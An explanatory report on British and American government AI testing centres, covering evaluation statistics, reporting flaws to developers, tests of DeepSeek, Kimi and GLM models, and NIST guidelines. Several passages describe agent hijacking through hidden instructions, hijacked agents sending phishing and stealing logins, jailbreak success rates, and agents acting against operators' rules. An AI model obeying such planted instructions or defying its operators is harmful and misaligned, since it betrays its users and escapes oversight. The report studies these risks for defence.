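Ten runs can still be enough if officials only want to know whether a model can complete an attack at all, since a single genuine success shows that it can. Ten failures are weaker evidence, because the Wilson interval for 0 successes in 10 runs reaches about 28 per cent. A model that failed every time might still succeed in more than a quarter of future attempts.

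### From a fixed test to similar tasks

These calculations apply to one task under one set-up, but a government usually wants to know about a whole class of tasks, such as breaking into company networks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that readers can confuse when they see only a single score. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its expected score on all the similar questions that the testers might have used.

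If a model always answers the same 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60 per cent, and repeating the test would add no information. Its generalized accuracy is less certain, because another 100 questions might be easier or harder. If the original questions were a random sample, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for generalized accuracy would be about 50 to 69 per cent.

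Most models are less consistent than this, so two sources of variation matter. Let B be the variation in the model's success rate from one question to another, and W the average variation between repeated answers to the same question. With n questions and m runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy, W/(nm);
- for generalized accuracy, B/n + W/(nm).

Extra runs reduce only the term containing W, so testers need more questions to reduce B/n. A centre that runs the same 40 cyber challenges a thousand times will know very precisely how a model does on those 40 but will still be unsure about the model's cyber ability in general.

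The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a comparison between models. The NIST study tested 22 models on three public benchmarks. NIST's *New Report* explains that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer would have reason to prefer the higher-scoring model for answering those exact questions, but much weaker grounds for preferring it for science questions in general.

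The study also shows how to extract more information from the same data with generalized linear mixed models, statistical models that estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They can give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data. They can also help identify problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers had assigned was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models.

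The same average score can also come from different patterns of performance. A group of models scored about 83 per cent on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. Their answers to the same question varied more between runs on the logic problems, while the larger differences on the table problems were between questions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that narrower uncertainty intervals around a score don't show whether it carries over to other kinds of task or to real use. If every puzzle in a cyber test has a planted weakness and no defenders, evaluators still won't know how the model would do against a well-defended company, however precise their estimate is.

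### Reporting to the developer

Testers normally give their findings to the developer first, so that it can fix problems before the public or an attacker learns of them. The clearest evidence that this works comes from accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks on websites for its user. CAISI found two new security weaknesses that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but ran the attack tests on the released version, so customers were probably already using it when the weaknesses were found.

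From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by changing product settings, correcting how it enforced its policies and training its filters further, and UK AISI then tested again. The institute judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked across the whole system set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned the attacker.

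The two government bodies also tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic uses to block harmful requests and answers. Anthropic patched specific weaknesses and improved the filters' ability to detect disguised requests. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones.

These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in presenting the cooperation as a success. Neither company published attack success rates from before and after the fixes, which would have shown how much the protection improved. But both describe specific changes, which NIST publicly endorsed as "concrete security improvements". The accounts are much better evidence of an effect on products than the 2024 joint tests were. They do not show that a government test delayed a launch, and neither company mentions a delay.

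Both companies also conclude that ongoing work finds more than a single test before launch. It is the best answer to short test windows, which limited both joint tests in 2024. In the later work on OpenAI's safeguards, UK AISI met the company's teams about once a week for several months and did not have to start again with each model. Testers can also save time within a short window by using a tool released by UK AISI, which stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough and uses the remaining computing power where the uncertainty is greater.

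Even when testing is ongoing, a new model still needs to be tested before release because it may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Testing after release can still reveal weaknesses in a product that the developer controls, but by then people have been exposed to them.

### Deciding what to publish

The centres publish only part of their work. UK AISI withheld its biology results after the o1 test. It gave no detailed reason, but describing where a model helps with dangerous biology could help someone planning harm. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Publishing results for the unreleased models could have revealed companies' unannounced products. The published tests may therefore not be typical of all the centres' tests.

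## 2025: the turn to security and the tests of Chinese models

In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their testing centres. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June. The British institute dropped one subject but otherwise carried on much as before. The US centre kept its existing work and also began comparing Chinese models with American ones. It has since published evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

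### The UK change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons development, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The table compares the tasks in the institute's 2023 founding paper with its work after the change.

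| Founding paper, 2023 | After February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether models help with cyber attacks and with chemical or biological weapons | The same, with closer ties to the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre | Kept and strengthened |
| Test safeguards | Still a research area | Kept |
| Study loss of human control | Still a research area, now split into alignment, control and autonomy | Kept |
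| Study manipulation, persuasion and effects on democracy | Still a research area, under the name "human influence" | Mostly kept |
| Study biased answers and discrimination | Left to other programmes in the ministry | Dropped |
| Consider both open and closed models | Take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed | Kept, with more emphasis on foreign models |
| Crime mentioned only briefly, mainly cyber crime | A criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, that also covers child sexual abuse images | Added |

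Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly improved over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not gain the benefits of AI without reducing its risks. Other programmes in his department were already dealing with bias. He had also told the institute to test models "wherever they come from", probably with China in mind, since DeepSeek's R1 model had attracted worldwide attention the month before.

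Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias. But dropping it probably made little difference in practice. Bias was in the 2023 plan, but the joint tests of 2024 covered biology, cybersecurity, software and safeguards, and none of the published results measured bias.

TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* points out that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and the effects of AI on society. Much of that work continued. In May 2025 the AI Security Institute was still investigating whether AI could disrupt society or manipulate opinion, according to the trade association techUK (2025). The institute still lists human influence and societal resilience among its research areas.

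Khlaaf (2025) raised a different objection in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She welcomed the prospect of the institute examining AI for military use, but warned that superficial checks could give unsafe systems official approval. She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day it announced the institute's new name. A separate government unit signed the agreement, so the institute didn't become a business partner of a company it tests, but the same minister was responsible for the unit and the institute.

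### The US change of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the American change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. It is unclear which limits he meant, since the institute could not regulate anyone and its guidelines were voluntary.

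| US AI Safety Institute | CAISI from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators | Kept and extended |
| Main government contact for companies on testing | The same | Kept |
| Guidelines on misuse and other risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with more emphasis on security |
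| Tests with defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies | Tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and the White House science office | Kept, with more emphasis on intelligence |
| Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation and support for US dominance of international standards | Changed |
| No comparable task | Comparing US and adversary systems, and tracking foreign adoption and competition | Added |
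| No comparable task | Looking for backdoors and covert influence in adversaries' systems | Added |

CAISI's new task list required it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and didn't mention loss of human control, a risk that Kyle said in his letter Britain must not ignore.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

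CAISI kept the centre's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued its work on agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email, website or file so that an AI agent reading it abandons the user's task and does something harmful. NIST describes an earlier test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which staff used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools. CAISI later applied the old institute's methods to foreign models as well, running hijacking attacks on DeepSeek.

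### The AI Action Plan

In his opening statement to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July 2025, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan gave CAISI the further duty of working with American developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models. CAISI was also to help include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of cyber incident response teams, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

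The plan also told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate", publish evaluations of their censorship and their agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. This instruction to examine political content applied only to Chinese models, but it came just after Britain had told its institute to stay out of questions of bias and free speech. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that CAISI cannot issue regulations but that its evaluations could prompt other bodies to do so.

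### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best US model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the best US model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. In scores that CAISI published in December, GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent of the Cybench cyber challenges, against 40 per cent for V3.1, but on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the best US model led by only 90.2 to 89.0 per cent.

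The result also depends on the American model chosen for comparison. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table and lost on the two cyber tests. A company looking for a model to download in autumn 2025 therefore had good reason to consider DeepSeek for work in science, mathematics or software, if it could manage the security risks.

NIST said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable US models, but it based this on one US model, which cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the US model as GPT-5 mini. The comparison shows that an American company offered a cheaper alternative, but not that American models were cheaper in general.

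The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents based on R1-0528, its most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow hijackers' instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US reference models. Minor choices in the test set-up cannot explain such a large difference.

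The political test found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the US models did. It used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, and the pattern held in both English and Chinese, according to iHLS. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the models repeated these narratives. The test could detect only one government's line, so it doesn't measure political bias in general.

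MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* reports that CAISI described the results as preliminary and said that including a model did not mean endorsing it. Lutnick was less cautious, saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results support a warning about DeepSeek's models, but not his claim about foreign AI in general, because CAISI had tested only one Chinese company.

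### Two Kimi models

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI used eight benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, general and scientific knowledge, and mathematics. It concluded that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading US models.

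The word "modestly" fits most of the scores. Kimi matched V3.1 on Cybench at 40 per cent and led on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, by 56.2 per cent to 54.8. Its lead was much larger on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, where it scored 50.5 per cent against 36.7. On SMT 2025, a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, Kimi outscored every US model in the table, with 93.1 per cent against GPT-5's 91.8.

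CAISI found that the language of a question affected how closely Kimi followed the Communist Party line. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, about 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of this agreement. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so these scores cannot be compared with the earlier ones. It published no results on cost or hijacking this time. Few people were using the model, which after a month had about a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age.

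The US and UK centres jointly tested a later model, Kimi K3, and published preliminary cyber results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 well below the strongest US models but above GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June.

One test was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. On "The Last Ones", the UK institute's 32-step simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

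K3 also completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be from about 2 to 40 per cent. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result applies to small, weakly defended systems. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model the centre had evaluated and put it about 8 months behind the US frontier. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved and whether the tasks are public.

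| Benchmark | Subject | Public tasks? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
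| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | No | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score (points) | – | – | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

DeepSeek was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks.

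The cost comparison largely reversed the 2025 result. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI had chosen GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only US model that was neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests nor significantly more expensive per token. It compared the cost of tasks that both models had solved, using their developers' prices. CAISI published no findings on V4 Pro's security or political content, although the Action Plan had called for evaluations of political content.

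### How CAISI turned test scores into months

The V4 report gives nine benchmark scores, but the estimate of 8 months uses data from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. CAISI combined them with a method based on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students and questions. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

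p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier tasks. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Success on a difficult task is then stronger evidence of high ability than success on one that nearly every model can solve.

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek has a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance.

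To convert points into months, CAISI plotted the models' abilities against their release dates and fitted a straight line to each country's frontier models. The US line reached a given level roughly 8 months before the Chinese one. A simpler check gave a similar result, as V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 8 months earlier.

DeepSeek's combined score has a margin of error of 28 points either way. The US frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so that margin equals less than a month of progress. The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which would put it only 2 months behind.

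The estimate also depends on how the tests are weighted, and no weighting is neutral. CAISI gave each of the five subjects equal weight, so among the nine published scores ARC-AGI-2 counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and very well in mathematics, so equal weights for all nine tests would probably have produced a shorter lag. CAISI's choice is defensible, because the mathematics scores are so close to 100 per cent that they barely separate the models.

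### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed by four months. In July, UK AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, found shorter lags than the V4 report had. It found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and comparable in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

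| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and US frontier models, five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models and the frontier | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier US models, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open models and the frontier, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |

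CAISI's figure of 8 months measures the gap between two countries' models, while Epoch's figure of 4 months measures the gap between open models and the frontier. This difference probably explains little of the disagreement, because the strongest open models of 2026 were mostly Chinese. Differences in the tests are likely to matter more, because V4 Pro looked much better on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen.

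The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows while US companies release new models and shrinks when a strong open model appears. GLM-5.2 came out nearly two months after CAISI tested V4 Pro and was much better at cyber tasks, scoring 39 per cent on CTF-Archive-Diamond against an estimated 32 per cent for V4 Pro. UK AISI's range and CAISI's cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 therefore agree reasonably well. For cyber policy in mid-2026, a lag of 4 to 7 months is a better guide than one of 8 months.

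A lag in months also doesn't measure how many people can use a capability. A government that restricts a powerful closed model may have only a few months before anyone can download an open one with similar capabilities.

### Whether the Commerce Department's interest affected the results

It is reasonable to ask whether a Chinese company could get a fair result from the centre. The Commerce Department promotes American business, and Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to do so. The centre also has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it uses their models as the standard of comparison.

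There are signs of bias in how officials presented the results. NIST generalised from one US model in its 2025 headline on cost. It said in its summary that DeepSeek lagged behind the best US models, but did not mention that DeepSeek V3.1 beat the American open-weight model on most tests. Lutnick then made claims that went well beyond the evidence.

The measurements themselves look sounder. For V4 Pro, CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond result to rule out errors in running the model. To avoid understating GLM-5.2's ability on mathematics problems, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

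CAISI also published findings favourable to Chinese developers. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model resisted custom-made attacks better than other open models did, but less well than closed US models. These results are evidence against the idea that CAISI always finds what the department wants to hear. The joint work on Kimi K3 is also somewhat reassuring, because the British institute has no duty to promote American AI.

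The security comparisons need more careful interpretation. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the US models with the filters their developers add for public use, and the Chinese models without extra filters. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between using an American online service and running a Chinese model on their own servers. It doesn't show which model would be safer if both had the same protection, and Z.ai's online service might have given different results.

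### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of the work on capabilities, including the tests on mathematics, science questions, software repair and most cyber skills. The Chinese models are free to download, and most of the benchmarks are public. CAISI also publishes its token budgets and uses a standard agent from Inspect, the UK institute's free testing software. Outsiders can't fully repeat the US side of the newer cyber comparisons, because CAISI tested some American models without the filters that are switched on in the public versions.

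Other findings depend on tasks that CAISI has not released. These include PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, and the newer tests of hijacking and of safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. CAISI has good reason to withhold the biology questions, but outsiders cannot check the scores.

The estimated 8-month lag depends largely on the private tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but by 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, which use private tasks. The private tests may be the better measure of ability, because answers to public tests can end up in training data. ARC-AGI-2 is easier to trust than PortBench because an independent foundation holds its tasks and could check the result. CAISI could make PortBench more credible by letting the UK institute run it.

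### Use in procurement and trade policy

The reports seem to have influenced political debate more than they have influenced rules. CAISI's work could most directly affect procurement through its agreement with the General Services Administration, which NIST says will support evaluation when the government buys AI for its USAi platform. A finding on hijacking could matter a great deal there, because an agency's AI agent may read emails and documents from strangers. There is no public evidence that a CAISI score has decided a purchase.

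The Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to Yeni Şafak. In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives proposed a wider ban covering all Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their proposals have not become law. Yeni Şafak does not mention CAISI's evaluations as a reason for the exclusion or the proposed ban. The chairmen's investigation drew on company documents, classified briefings and talks with federal agencies, so CAISI's work may have contributed without public credit.

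The chairmen also said that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are competitive and much cheaper. That fits CAISI's 2026 result for DeepSeek V4 Pro better than its 2025 claim that DeepSeek cost more. Airbnb and DoorDash were among the companies that had adopted Chinese models. The investigation did not establish that using them had led to a cyber attack or a data leak at any company it examined.

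The link to trade policy is weaker still. Under its 2025 mandate, CAISI is to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. An estimate of China's lag could help officials judge whether restrictions on advanced chips are working, but the published evaluations do not show how much of the lag comes from a shortage of chips.

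## How the centres' guidelines become standards, 2023 to 2026

Besides testing models, the US centre writes advice on how others should test and secure them. No company has to follow this advice, but it can become compulsory if a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. This has already happened in cybersecurity with NIST's SP 800-171, a guideline for protecting sensitive government information on private computers. The Pentagon put it into its contracts, so suppliers that handle such information now have to follow it.

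The table explains four terms that news reports often mix up.

| Term | Meaning | Who decides on it | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Advice on how to do a job well | The agency that publishes it | No |
| Benchmark | A set of tasks with a scoring method | Whoever builds it | No |
| Technical standard | An agreed method or specification | The members of a standards body | Only if a law or contract requires it |
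| Binding rule | A requirement with a penalty for breaking it | A legislature, a regulator or the parties to a contract | Yes |

A centre usually publishes a guideline as a draft, collects public comments, revises the text and publishes a final version. A standards body can then use the guideline as the basis for a standard, which its members negotiate and approve. A law or contract may later make the standard compulsory. Some guidelines become compulsory without going through a standards body, as SP 800-171 did. Benchmarks can be included at any stage. For example, a guideline may explain how to use one, and a contract may require a minimum score.

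### Who does which part

The US centre focuses on frontier models and publishes most of its advice in the NIST AI 800 series. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) is much older and covers computing more broadly, including cybersecurity and digital identity. The two sometimes work together, as they did on NIST AI 800-3, the paper on statistics.

Neither of them can adopt an international standard. That is up to private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in which experts from companies, governments and universities negotiate the text. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also private, coordinates US participation.

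NIST can give standards bodies a text to start from, which it calls a "zero draft". In 2025 it published an outline of a zero draft on testing AI systems and took comments until 12 September. NIST intends the document to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. Zero drafts are the most direct path from NIST's advice to a formal standard, though a standards body can rewrite or ignore them.

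### NIST AI 800-2: how to run a benchmark

A benchmark score depends on the prompts, tools and computing budget used in the test, so readers who do not know these details cannot tell how far to trust it. CAISI published a draft guideline on this problem, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems. CAISI based the draft partly on its experience of testing frontier models with American companies.

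The first part of the draft covers choosing what to measure and a benchmark that measures it. An agency buying a coding assistant might care about average performance, while one assessing a danger might need the best or worst result a model can produce. Evaluators should also check whether the model was trained on the questions. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) describes one method, the canary string, a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's makers place in its files. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included those files. A model may still have been trained on copies without the string, so failing to reproduce it does not prove that the test was new to the model.

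The second part covers running the test. Evaluators have to balance comparability between models, relevance to real use, cost, and getting the best performance from each model. DCOD gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens so that one model cannot beat another simply by using far more computing power. But the British institute has found cyber tasks that models solve only with more than 10 million tokens, so a limit that makes a comparison fair could also hide a dangerous ability. CAISI wants evaluators to record such settings, track results and look for faults in the test.

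The third part covers analysis and reporting. Evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in their scores, consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. The draft treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice.

### The comments on AI 800-2

Researchers at Princeton University wanted the guideline to cover reliability as well as accuracy. Two agents can each score 70 per cent on 100 tasks but differ in reliability. If the first always solves the same 70, a user can avoid giving it the other 30. If the second has a 70 per cent chance of solving each task and tries every task five times, it would succeed all five times on only about 17.

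CAISI's draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the Princeton group, argues that repeated attempts should be a basic requirement. It also recommends rewording instructions, asking agents how confident they are, and recording how much harm their failures cause. The group had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, but the argument for repeated attempts holds even if the trend is wrong.

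Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups were more concerned about what evaluators choose to measure. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the National Fair Housing Alliance used the draft to test language models that recommended houses to buyers. The alliance was looking for racial steering, in which an adviser directs people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the first part of the guideline covers the most important decisions, because a well-run test can still miss discrimination if nobody set out to measure it.

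The groups asked NIST to involve legal and compliance staff in designing tests, to support benchmarks for fields such as housing and lending, and to advise evaluators on what to do when they find harm. They also wanted human checks, and in the housing trial, people reviewing the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The trial is good evidence for the groups' point about objectives. Their request for mandatory discrimination tests is harder to meet because the guideline is voluntary.

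Comments on the draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December. But other evaluators are already using the draft. NAAIMES, the international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to it in its July 2026 guidance for more detail on testing agents.

NIST has meanwhile started other drafts on evaluation. AI 200-2, from August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). In November the US centre published a draft on measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI system. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments. The draft is numbered SP 2400-801, so the AI 800 series no longer contains all the centre's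 guidelines.

### NIST AI 800-1: managing misuse

The centre's first guideline is about deliberate misuse of powerful models, for example to develop weapons or carry out cyber attacks. The centre published a draft on 26 July 2024, a task set by President Biden's executive order on AI. JD Supra's *AI Testing* explains that the draft had seven objectives, each with recommended practices. They cover predicting possible misuse, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, deciding whether to release the model, and responding to misuse after release.

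A second draft followed in January 2025, with comments due by 15 March. President Trump revoked the executive order during the comment period. NIST's page for the work, *Guidelines* (2024), still described the document as a second public draft, and NIST does not appear to have completed it since. The draft's advice is more demanding than AI 800-2's because it covers what a developer should do about a dangerous model as well as how to test one. That may partly explain why the draft stalled under an administration that opposes burdens on developers, but NIST has not given a reason.

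### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 CAISI launched a programme on standards for AI agents. Agents from different companies need common ways to connect to other systems, and those systems need to know whom an agent is acting for. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the work into three parts:

- helping industry develop agent standards, and promoting US leadership in international standards bodies;
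- supporting open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents and other programs communicate;
- research on agent security and identity.

CAISI requested comments by 9 March on security threats, safeguards and ways of assessing them. ITL requested comments by 2 April on how organisations should identify agents and control their access, and received more than 600 responses. CAISI also planned meetings from April on what was stopping particular industries from adopting agents.

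The main result of the identity work so far is a list of ten design principles, which NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026; summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*). Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only the access it needs for as long as it needs it. People should step in when the stakes are high. A separate system should decide what the agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

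An agent that reads a user's email and manages their calendar might receive a message from a stranger with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. If the agent shares the user's login, it may be able to do so. If it has its own login, which covers only email and the calendar, the file system will deny it access even when it tries to follow the instructions. This protection does not depend on the model recognising the attack, which matters because the centre's own tests have shown that attackers can easily hijack some agents.

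NIST acknowledges that existing technology does not fully meet all ten tenets. Demonstrations and a detailed practice guide are still to come. By December the initiative had a reasonable design for agent identity but apparently no adopted standard.

In October 2026 the US centre also issued ten voluntary practices, with the NSA and CISA, for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules during training or testing. One is to confirm that containment has worked before letting agents resume, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The work came out of the AI Action Plan and a workshop in May with more than 400 participants. NIST now plans to update its general guide to security incidents, SP 800-61, and may add a section on AI misuse and malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

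### Tests with secret questions

Two newer projects keep their questions private so that developers cannot train models on them.

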